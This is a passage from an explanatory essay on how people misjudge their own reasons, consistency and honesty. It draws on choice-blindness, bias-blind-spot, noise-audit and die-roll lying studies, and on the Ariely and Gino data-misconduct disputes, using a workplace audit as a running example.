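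Researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). It is less certain that participants really fail to notice the swap. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility more directly, using a computer instead of a card trick, and reached a different conclusion.

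In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they looked at a sheet showing all the pairs and picked out 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't clearly reported at the time. Some said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key. Most of those who had reported nothing said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of these ten people admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

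With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the unreported swaps. Participants' pupils also widened, as they do in surprise, when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap.

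Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. The evidence is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces. People who see both pictures again may work out which one they must have preferred, without having noticed the swap at the time. In the face experiment, people's pupils also widened at swaps they neither reported nor identified later, so wider pupils may not always mean conscious detection. The original card trick could also have been more convincing than swaps on a computer, because people expect computers to make mistakes.

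If Grassi and colleagues are right, some participants in choice blindness experiments noticed that their choices had been switched but were reluctant to contradict the experimenter. The experiments would then overstate how little access people have to the causes of their own judgements. That is hardly better for an audit, since it would mean that people knowingly defend decisions they didn't make just because someone in charge assumes they did.

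How people are questioned can also change how much they notice. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice blindness procedure, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided participants through a description of how they had chosen. Participants detected the swap much more often after this guidance. People may therefore have more access to their choices than their answers to a simple "Why?" suggest. But remembering which face they chose is easier than knowing what caused the choice, so this result doesn't show that guided participants would have noticed that position affected their choice of stockings.

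### How the gap produces the bias blind spot

Suppose the worker inspects a friend's machine and wonders whether friendship made her lenient. She searches her memory, finds no thought like "he's my friend, so I'll let it pass", and concludes that she was fair. When her supervisor passes a machine belonging to one of his own friends, she can't search his thoughts, so she sees only that he passed it and suspects favouritism.

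The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. Following earlier work by Emily Pronin, *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) attributes it to two errors. In the introspection illusion, people treat introspection as good evidence about their own bias, although biases mostly work unconsciously, where introspection cannot detect them. In naive realism, people tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so finding no bias in their thoughts seems to confirm what they already believed.

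Pronin, Lin and Ross first measured the blind spot in 2002. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants read short accounts of biases, such as self-serving attribution, then rated how susceptible they and others were. The others included the average American, their classmates and fellow travellers at an airport. Participants rated themselves as less susceptible, and later preregistered experiments confirmed the result. When the other person was a parent, the difference disappeared for all but one bias. For that one, they rated the parent as less biased than themselves.

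In 2007, Pronin and Kugler asked Harvard students how they had rated their own bias and that of other students. The students said they judged themselves mainly by looking for biased thoughts and motives, and judged other students mainly by how people in general behave. Pronin and Kugler also taught some participants that unconscious processes affect judgement, which limits what introspection can reveal. These participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others.

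A person who claims to be less biased than others could be right. Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly individuals make this claim. They tested 27 items on 172 people recruited online and kept 14. Each item describes a bias, which participants rated in themselves and in the average American. The score is the average difference between the two ratings. Answers to the 14 items agreed well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement that usually runs from 0 to 1, was .86), and scores were stable when 83 of the participants answered again after eight days. These figures show that the scores are reliable, but not that the claims are true.

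The claims appear to be untrue, or at least not to reflect better judgement. Blind-spot scores were unrelated to intelligence or general decision-making ability. But people with a larger blind spot took less notice of advice and benefited less from training intended to reduce a different bias. An inspector who is sure of her own objectivity may therefore be no worse at her job than her colleagues, but harder to correct.

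### A test of rival explanations

Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations of the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In the first, participants rated themselves and the average respondent on 14 biases, using a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves an average of 4.20 and the average respondent 4.73. The second experiment covered six biases, with averages of 4.36 and 4.84. Participants admitted to a fair amount of bias, but they attributed more of every bias to others.

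Participants with higher scores on reasoning tests and on a measure of open-mindedness had slightly larger blind spots. But people with larger blind spots were generally not right to claim that they were less biased. The second experiment also tested each participant for the six biases, and for five of them, participants with larger blind spots were no less biased than the rest. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality makes other qualities seem better.

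The introspection illusion received limited support. Unlike the Harvard students, participants said that they relied on general behaviour more than on introspection even when judging themselves, though by a smaller margin than when judging others. Relying on introspection for oneself but not for others explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. However, this test depends on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, which Nisbett and Wilson found untrustworthy. Pronin and Kugler's original result has the same weakness, so neither result is a good measure of how people actually judge themselves.

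Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the experiments create much of the effect. Participants typically read that psychologists have found a bias in people, then answer a question about the average person. A cooperative participant repeats what she has just read, but the statement gives her no information about herself. If this explanation is right, more people should place others above the middle of the scale than place themselves there, and ratings of others should vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants placed the average respondent above the middle, and 50% placed themselves there.

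These results are weaker support than they seem. If people rate others as more biased than themselves for any reason, more of their ratings of others will tend to fall above the middle of the scale. Ratings of others would also vary less if people knew little about the average person and guessed cautiously. A direct test would remove the statement that people show the bias and check whether the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others shrinks. The result for parents fits this explanation, but it also fits the finding that people judge individuals more kindly than "the average person".

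The blind spot is well established, but its cause is not, which makes it hard to know how to reduce it. Teaching people about unconscious bias reduced the blind spot in Pronin and Kugler's study, but the participants may have been repeating the lesson, and admitting to being as biased as others doesn't make a person less biased. Telling people about self-flattery doesn't reliably make them revise their self-ratings either. In their first experiment, Mandel and colleagues told participants that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average, then asked how an objective measure would rate them. Most (58%) thought their self-ratings were accurate, 22.5% thought they had been too hard on themselves, and only 19% thought they had been too kind.

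### Which self-report questions survive

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know some of the content of their own minds, which they distinguished from the processes that produce it. People know facts about their past, what they are attending to and what they intend, and they usually know more than an observer about their own sensations, emotions and opinions. A participant in Maier's experiment could truthfully report that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees, but the picture wasn't the process that solved the problem.

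Philosophers disagree about how accurately people report this content. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience, such as how detailed their mental images are or how much of what they see is clear. His opponents reply that mistakes in these difficult cases don't undermine simple reports, such as being in pain, and that careful questions about particular moments can make the harder reports more accurate. Audits depend on reports of intention and attention far more than on reports of mental imagery. Reports of intention and attention seem closer to the simple cases, but an auditor usually has no independent way to check them.

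People can also be right about the causes of their judgements. According to Nisbett and Wilson, this happens when the real cause comes readily to mind, is plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Professionals can report with some accuracy how much weight they give to different facts because they were taught what weight to give them. Their answers may show only that they remember the rule, not that they observed themselves applying it.

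The worker's answers to an auditor's questions therefore differ in value, even if she is completely candid.

| Question | What her answer is worth |
|---|---|
| "Which checks did you make on this machine?" | Useful soon after the event, subject to errors of memory |
| "What were you trying to do?" | Useful, since she usually knows her own intentions better than an observer does |
| "What rule were you taught for passing a machine?" | Good evidence that she knows the rule, but not that she follows it |
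| "Why did you fail this machine?" | Usually right if the cause was obvious, such as smoke from the motor |
| "Why did you pass this one?" | Weak evidence if several causes are plausible, or if the real one is not |
| "Did the end of the shift affect your decision?" | Little evidence, whether she answers yes or no |
| "Are you less biased than other inspectors?" | Little evidence of how biased she is |

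The auditor can find out whether the end of the shift matters by looking at the worker's choices instead of her reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings. If she passes more machines in her last hour than earlier in the day, and the machines are otherwise alike, the time is probably affecting her judgement, even if she sincerely denies it.

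## Why people and organisations think they are more consistent than they are

If the worker passes more machines in her last hour than earlier in the day, she is treating similar machines differently as well as misjudging her reasons, though she may sincerely call herself consistent. She could mean that she holds the same opinions as last year, that she would give the same machine the same verdict on another day, or that she does what she says she will do. People can overrate their consistency in each of these senses, though some of their claims are fair.

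### Remembering old opinions

A person who says her opinion hasn't changed is relying on her memory of the old one. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people largely reconstruct such memories. They start from what they think now, then ask whether they have reason to believe they used to think differently. Most people assume opinions are stable, so they usually conclude they have always thought what they think today. The theory also predicts that people who expect to have changed can overestimate how much they did. An inspector who has just finished a safety course expects to have improved, so she may remember her earlier work as worse than it was.

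People can change their minds without noticing. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described in PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, high school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including whether busing children to school would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, they discussed busing in groups, where someone working for the experimenters argued persuasively against their view. Many students changed their minds. When they tried to recall their original answers, they remembered them as close to their new opinions. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish not realising that one has responded to something from not knowing what caused the response.

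Gregory Markus found a similar pattern over a much longer period. His 1986 study used a survey that had recorded Americans' political opinions in 1973 and questioned the same people again in 1982. Their memories of what they had thought in 1973 were generally closer to their 1982 opinions than to the answers they had given at the time.

Noise in survey answers could also explain this second result. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that people's answers fluctuate greatly from one interview to the next, almost entirely at random. Some scholars conclude that people have stable underlying attitudes and that the fluctuations are measurement error. If so, a woman whose recorded answers differ may be right that she never changed her mind. Her mood in 1982 and how she read the question that year would affect both the answer she gave then and her memory of her earlier one, so the two would resemble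 each other even if she reconstructed nothing. The busing experiment is harder to explain this way, because the discussion pushed opinions in a known direction and the students' memories of their earlier opinions shifted the same way.

People's claims that their views have stayed the same are more reliable for some opinions than for others. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe earlier research by Philip Converse, in which answers to some political questions varied almost randomly over time while "symbolic" attitudes were much more stable. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades and only a minority of individual attitudes changed, gradually. Someone who says she has always supported the same party therefore deserves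 more trust than someone who says she has always held the same view of a tax rule she seldom thinks about.

### Judging the same case twice

People can have good reasons to change an opinion, so a stricter test of consistency, the repeat-judgement test, gives the same person the same case twice. Researchers hide the repeated case among new ones and wait long enough for the person to forget it. The information and conditions must stay the same, and the person must not learn anything in between that would justify a different answer. Ordinary work rarely meets these requirements.

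Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, ran such a test on seven experienced software consultants. In three half-day sessions about a month apart, the consultants read descriptions of changes to a real web-based system and estimated how many hours each would take them. Six of the tasks appeared twice, in different sessions and at different places in the booklet. Grimstad and Jørgensen calculated the percentage by which the higher estimate exceeded the lower, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50%.

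The two estimates differed by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. They were identical in only seven of the 42 pairs, and every consultant had at least one pair in which one estimate was at least double the other. For the same task, one consultant went from 16 hours to 40 and another from 80 to 30. The second estimate was higher than the first in 18 pairs and lower in 17, so most of the variation looks like noise rather than the consultants becoming more cautious or more confident.

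The correlation between first and second estimates was nonetheless fairly high, at .7. The tasks ranged from about an hour's work to a week or more, and a consultant can easily tell a large task from a small one while being unsure how large it is. A manager who looked only at the correlation would miss how much a quoted price could depend on the day she asked for it. Adding up many small estimates helps less than she might expect. When Grimstad and Jørgensen totalled each consultant's six tasks, the two totals still differed by a median of 36%.

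The sample of seven was very small, and the researchers chose most of them for having been especially accurate or inaccurate in an earlier experiment. The consultants probably looked more consistent in the study than they are at work, because the task descriptions were more precise than usual and any consultant who recognised a repeated task could have tried to match the earlier answer. The study didn't measure how consistent the consultants believed they were, so it can't show directly that they overrated themselves. But Grimstad and Jørgensen, who expected some inconsistency, were surprised to find so much.

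The study does not clearly show whether the consultants who had been more accurate in the earlier experiment were also more consistent. The correlation between inaccuracy and inconsistency was −.3, but it became .4 when the researchers left out one unusual consultant.

Consistency also varies by profession. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research by Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers. A forecaster who claims to judge like cases alike may well be right, but the same claim from a stockbroker deserves more doubt. Years of experience can't show whether either claim is true, since both professions have many experienced people.

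### Noise audits

An organisation also claims consistency when it promises to treat like customers alike. It can check this with a noise audit, in which several of its professionals independently judge the same cases and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2021 book *Noise*. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Sibony discussed why noise is less familiar than bias, which researchers have studied much more. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, quotes the book's thesis: "wherever there is judgment, there is noise — and more of it than we think".

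A well-known example comes from an insurance company where underwriters, who decide what to charge for a policy, independently priced the same cases. Executives expected the prices to differ a little, but they differed far more.

This result concerns the company's consistency and can't show how well any one underwriter would repeat her own judgement. If one underwriter always quotes £10,000 for a certain risk and her colleague always quotes £15,000, each would pass a repeat-judgement test, yet the customer's price depends on who picks up the file. If both instead varied from day to day around £12,500, the company might find a similar gap between them, but each would also disagree with herself. An audit that collects one answer from each person can't distinguish these situations, which need different remedies. Common pricing rules could bring the first pair together, while the second pair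 might need to average several independent judgements.

The consultants all estimated the same software tasks, and each estimated them twice. Two consultants' first estimates of the same task differed by a median of about 89%, compared with 50% between one consultant's first and second estimates. The difference between consultants is expected to be larger because it includes each person's own variation as well as lasting differences between people.

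Differences between professionals can also have causes other than noise. In an older study that Grimstad and Jørgensen describe, 14 project leaders estimated the same software project. Their estimates averaged 28 person-months, with a standard deviation of 18. Grimstad and Jørgensen don't treat this spread as a measure of individual inconsistency, partly because the project description was incomplete and the leaders may have imagined different software. An insurer has the same problem if one underwriter assumes a factory has sprinklers and another assumes it doesn't.

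A noise figure also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Quotes of £10,000 and £15,000 differ by 50% of the lower quote, 40% of their average and 33% of the higher one. Averages and medians can differ too, as the consultants' 71% and 50% did. Two audits that report different percentages may have found about the same amount of noise, so a firm that reports a single percentage should give the formula with it.

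Executives can easily underestimate how much their underwriters disagree because the company's records don't show it. Each file holds one price from one underwriter, with reasons that sound sensible to a colleague. Nobody pays a second underwriter to price a policy the company has already sold, and a customer who was quoted too high a price may buy elsewhere. The company could have good data on its average losses and still not know how much its underwriters' prices differ.

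### Predicting one's own good behaviour

Auditors also ask the worker to predict what she will do, for example whether she will cut the power before opening a machine next month. She can be inconsistent even if her opinion never changes, because she may not do what she predicted.

People generally expect to behave better than their peers. As with the honesty ratings that Tappin and McKay collected, this gap alone can't show whether people misjudge themselves or their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, therefore compared people's predictions with what people actually did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures for two of these studies and for a similar study of voting. *On the psychology of self-prediction* credits the voting study to a later paper by Epley and Dunning.

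| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. In all three cases, people overestimated their own good behaviour by at least 23 percentage points and other people's by no more than 13. If anything, they were slightly too generous about their peers too, rather than unduly cynical.

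Epley and Dunning traced part of the error to how people use base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. In their last two studies, participants readily used base rates to predict what others would do but were unwilling to use them for themselves. For example, a student who knows that fewer than half of her classmates bought a daffodil last year will lower her forecast for the student beside her, but will still expect to buy one herself because she intends to.

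People can understand how a situation affects others' behaviour and still expect it not to affect their own. In a later study by Balcetis and Dunning, students said they were about 90% likely to help a research assistant who spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, whether they were alone or in a group of three. For other students, they predicted that being in the group would reduce helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students had overestimated how helpful others would be, but they were nearly right about how much difference the group would make.

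The same error can make people refuse help that would work. Dunning describes research by Koehler, White and John in which participants expected a service that offered savings tips and monitored spending to help other people, but thought it would hardly affect whether they met their own budgets. Participants randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to meet their goals. An inspector who is sure of her own good intentions may likewise see a checklist as useful for her less careful colleagues.

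Self-predictions are still informative. In one of the voting studies, people who said they would vote were more likely to do so than people who said they wouldn't (a correlation of .51). But other students who knew only five facts about a person's view of the election predicted that person's behaviour about as well (.48). Like many self-ratings of ability, the self-predictions were roughly right about how people compared with each other but too high overall.

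Some people also predict their own average behaviour accurately. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller asked children at a summer school on Mallorca how many sweets they would give to other children, then a week later asked them to donate. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' donations accurately. Dunning attributes the difference to collectivist cultures putting more weight on social obligations and less on personal will, but the children may also have differed in other ways.

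Almost all of this evidence concerns acts that people admire, such as giving, helping and voting. It therefore gives more reason to doubt a worker's promise to follow a safety rule, which people also admire, than her prediction of what she'll have for lunch. Asking for a prediction can also change what people do. In a telephone study, students who had predicted that they would vote did so substantially more often than students nobody had asked. An overconfident prediction may therefore come partly true because someone made it.

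### The judgement from another day

Inconsistency is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because people may later see the right answer but rarely see the judgement they would have made on another day. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a study by Uri Simonsohn in which the weather affected how much weight reviewers of college applications gave to academic qualities. A reviewer who reads an application on a cloudy day can find reasons for her verdict in the file, but she can't look up the verdict she would have reached in sunshine. Even if she suspected that the weather had influenced her, she could learn little about its effect through introspection.

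Rereading the application doesn't solve the problem. If she remembers her first verdict, she will probably repeat it, so the agreement is poor evidence that she judges consistently. If she has forgotten it and kept no record, she has nothing to compare the new verdict with. A language model's claim that it never abandons a correct answer has a similar weakness, because a single conversation contains no second run for comparison.

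People can miss their own broken predictions, even though they experience both the promise and the outcome, because they tend to remember an experience as having matched their forecast. They may also be especially quick to forget their own misconduct, and they can treat a lapse as an exception. Balcetis and Dunning found that people predicting who would give to charity thought mainly about character, but switched to thinking about circumstances once they themselves had the chance to give. A worker who excuses a lapse in this way can make the same confident prediction for the following week.

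## How people act dishonestly and still think themselves honest

If the maintenance worker treats every skipped step as an exception, she can break the rule each week and still think herself honest. To study how people do this, researchers first have to establish that someone lied, which is hard because liars try to hide it. One solution is to let people lie with no risk of exposure and look for evidence of lying in the group's results.

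### Finding lies without identifying liars

In a die-roll experiment, participants roll a die in private and report the number for money. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes the pioneering version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, who paid participants the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. If everyone told the truth, each number would make up about 16.7% of the reports. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave these results for 389 participants:

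| Number reported | Payment | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 35.0% |

Reports of four and five together exceed their honest shares by about 29 percentage points, so at least 29% of participants lied, allowing for chance. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, so those who reported one presumably rolled it. About 16.7% of participants must have rolled a six, but only 6.4% reported one, so about 38% of those who rolled a six told the truth. The surplus of fours is odder, because anyone who lied to claim a four could have claimed a five just as safely and earned more.

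A simpler version pays for half of the possible rolls. In *Beyond attention*, participants rolled 25 times, and honest reports would have shown a win about 50% of the time. Suppose 100 people roll once each and 70 claim a win. About 50 really won, so about 20 of the 50 losers lied:

share of losers who lied = (claimed wins − expected wins) / expected losses = (70 − 50) / 50 = 40%

Luck can't plausibly explain 70 claimed wins, because the number of real wins has a standard deviation of only 5. But the researcher can't tell which 20 of the 70 claimants lied. Having each person roll repeatedly exposes only the most blatant liars. Someone who claims 15 wins in 25 rolls may just be lucky, but an honest person would win all 25 only about once in 33 million attempts.

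### Most people lie less than they could

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare studies with different payments, one can calculate how much of the possible dishonest gain a group took:

share taken = (average payment claimed − average honest payment) / (maximum payment − average honest payment)

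A group of honest people scores about 0, and a group in which everyone claims the maximum scores 1. In the table above, the average claim was 3.52, the honest average is 2.5 and the maximum is 5, so participants took about 41% of the possible gain. Across all the studies, people took only about a quarter of the possible gain, even when stakes rose 500-fold. The results also seem relevant outside the laboratory, since Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which behaviour in these experiments correlated well with cheating elsewhere.

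A group can take a quarter of the possible gain because everyone exaggerates a little or because a quarter of its members lie as much as they can. The average is the same in both cases, but the surplus of fours shows that at least some people exaggerate by less than they could.

Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations with new experiments and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) suggests that the wish to look honest explains many of the smaller lies. More participants told partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see the true outcome than when he could check it later. Claiming four rather than five makes a lie more believable only if the experimenter doesn't know the truth. If participants had held back only to protect their opinion of themselves, it shouldn't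 have mattered whether he could check.

*The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered more kinds of experiment: die rolls, coin flips, puzzles that participants score themselves, and games in which one player can mislead another. It combined 565 experiments, which together included 44,050 choices. A similar percentage of people lied about die rolls and about puzzles, but those who lied about die rolls lied to a much greater degree. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial evidence of publication bias. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concludes that dishonesty "is not simply an individual characteristic" but depends on the situation and its temptations.

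Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists check published research, objects that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. This seems a good reason not to treat any average as the general rate of lying. But individual studies also show that people often pass up safe and profitable lies, so the objection hardly affects that finding.

### Self-concept maintenance

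In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can without thinking worse of themselves, which they called self-concept maintenance. According to the theory, the limit depends partly on how easily people can describe the act as something other than cheating, and partly on how much they are thinking about their own standards. For example, a worker might be able to take a pen home without feeling like a thief, but not to take the price of a pen from the petty cash. She might also leave the pen if someone has just mentioned stealing.

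Mazar, Amir and Ariely's best-known experiment tested the effect of thinking about standards. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. The 229 participants first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. They then searched matrices (grids of numbers) for pairs that added up to ten. Half of them kept the worksheet and only reported their score, so they could cheat. In this group, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 matrices on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who handed in their worksheets solved just over three, whatever they had recalled, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

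Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants, using materials that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered the 19 laboratories that met the study's conditions or had obtained an exception before anyone saw the data.

| Difference in matrices claimed | Original | Replication (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Commandments minus books, when cheating was possible | −1.45 | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
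| Cheating possible minus not possible, after recalling books | 1.16 | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.34) |
| Cheating possible minus not possible, after recalling the Commandments | −0.35 | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.44) |

The reminder did not reduce cheating, and the results hardly varied between laboratories. Medical Xpress (2018) reports suggestions that smaller groups, or students' greater awareness of research on dishonesty, might explain why the results differed from those of the original study. Neither suggestion has much direct support.

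But participants who had recalled books hardly cheated either, so there was almost no cheating for a moral reminder to reduce. The replication is therefore stronger evidence against widespread cheating on this task than against moral reminders in general. The incentive was weak. The researchers paid $10 per matrix to only two randomly chosen participants out of 229, so a false claim was worth about nine cents on average. But the original study offered the same incentive and did report cheating.

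The original researchers counted correct answers on the worksheet for participants who couldn't cheat but used self-reports for the others, so an honest mistake would have looked like cheating. Verschuere and colleagues used self-reports for both groups, and this difference may have mattered. Honest mistakes can't explain the whole original result, however, because the participants who recalled the Commandments also scored themselves.

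The theory remains plausible, but much of its evidence is indirect. *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* points out that few studies have measured people's opinion of their own morals, and even fewer have changed it experimentally. The paper found that a better moral self-concept increased fraud, which suggests that people who feel good about their morals may allow themselves more dishonesty. If so, thinking oneself honest could cause dishonesty, as well as being a belief people protect afterwards.

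### Convenient descriptions and fair-looking procedures

People can protect their self-image by describing what they did in acceptable terms. In another of the 2008 experiments, participants claimed to have solved more matrices when they were paid in tokens, which they exchanged for cash moments later, than when they were paid in cash. Lying for a token may feel less like stealing. This experiment comes from the same disputed paper as the Ten Commandments study, so it needs independent support. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* provides some support for the general idea. It found that people lied more readily when they could use charity that cost them nothing as an excuse.

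A fair procedure can also help people act dishonestly and still think themselves honest. The psychologist Daniel Batson used the term "moral hypocrisy" for the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task offered raffle tickets and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest method. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%. As in a die-roll experiment, the researchers could not tell which of the nine had ignored the coin.

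People who flipped the coin still thought they had acted more morally than people who took the better task without flipping. Batson later labelled the sides of the coin so that participants couldn't decide afterwards which side had won, but they still gave themselves the better task more often than chance would predict. This bias disappeared when participants sat facing a mirror, which suggests that those without one had avoided comparing their conduct with their standards. The samples were small, and the mirror result in particular needs replication. An organisation could do much the same by holding a formal review and then overriding the unwelcome results, since its managers could still truthfully say that they held a review.

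### Believing a dishonest result

In an experiment by Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely (2011), some participants took a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page and scored higher than participants without the answers. They then looked over a second test, which had no answer key, and predicted higher scores on it than the others did. Their predictions were too high even when the researchers paid for accuracy.

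Participants who were fully aware of copying should have lowered their predictions. They may have deceived themselves about their ability, but not necessarily to protect their self-image. Someone who reads an answer can sincerely think "I knew that", because a familiar answer is hard to tell apart from one she would have come up with herself. In the error model, that would be an error of access rather than a self-favouring one.

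### Misremembering one's own conduct

People can also remember behaving better than they did. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson et al., 2020) reports five experiments in which 3,190 participants divided money with someone else and later recalled how much they had given. People tended to remember being more generous than they were, even when accurate answers earned them money. This error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they considered fair. It disappeared when they didn't feel responsible for the unfair division, which is hard to explain by ordinary forgetting.

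Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) studied cheating instead of stinginess and found a narrower effect. In their main experiment, 1,322 participants played a game in which they could cheat, and answered questions about it three weeks later. They were more likely to forget their cheating when forgetting gave them an excuse for another decision, such as keeping money they didn't deserve. Wanting a good self-image was not enough to make them forget.

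The two studies differ in the act, the delay and the method, so they don't contradict each other. Neither completely rules out that people deliberately misreported what they remembered, because they may have wanted to look good more than they wanted the payment for accuracy. If Galeotti and colleagues are right, the worker may remember her lapses least well when the auditor asks whether she should return a safety bonus.

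Kouchaki and Gino (2016) claimed that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear over time, which they called unethical amnesia. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) tried to replicate part of that work with imagined acts and found no such effect.

### Misconduct findings in honesty research

Ariely and Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School, wrote several influential papers on dishonesty, and other researchers have since challenged the data in some of them. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) counts two retractions for Ariely. One is a 2012 paper, written with Gino and others, on signing a form at the top. The other is a 2002 paper on deadlines, which the journal retracted in September 2026 after an analysis found signs of tampering and Ariely's co-author requested the retraction. Ariely said the data could not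 be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. He has denied fabricating data.

Harvard investigated four papers and concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", as quoted in The Atlantic. She denies this. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*). In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and no final judgement has been entered (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

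Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compared the data behind one study in Gino's 2020 paper with the file that investigators obtained from her survey account. He argues that the differences show how someone altered the data to produce the published result. Gino replies that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with the timeline of computer files on which Harvard relied. Gino sued Simmons and his fellow bloggers, so he isn't a neutral party, but readers can check his comparison.

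Even the original file can be in dispute. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a dataset that Gino presented in 2023 as proof that Harvard had used the wrong file. Harvard says she fabricated the dataset. She denies this, and Harvard's claim against her is still pending.

| Paper | Main claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and a co-author, 2002 | Imposed deadlines reduce procrastination | Retracted |
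| Ariely and a co-author, 2004 | People work differently for money than for favours | Expression of concern |
| Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008 | People cheat only as far as their self-image allows | Expression of concern; Ten Commandments experiment failed to replicate |
| Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely, 2011 | People who copy answers overestimate their ability | Not among Ariely's retractions or Harvard's four papers |
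| Ariely, Gino and others, 2012 | Signing a form at the top increases honesty | Retracted |
| Gino and a co-author, 2014 | Dishonesty increases creativity | Retracted |
| Gino and others, 2015 | Acting inauthentically makes people feel immoral | Retracted |
| Kouchaki and Gino, 2016 | People's memories of their unethical acts fade | Not among Harvard's four papers; related replication failed |
| Gino and others, 2020 | People's motives affect how immoral networking feels | Retracted |

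An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. The absence of one doesn't show that a result is sound, so the 2011 and 2016 findings deserve less weight until independent researchers have reproduced them. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's collaborators record who collected the data for each study, which can help readers judge individual papers. The die-roll syntheses and the memory studies by Carlson and Galeotti don't depend on either researcher's reputation.

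### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

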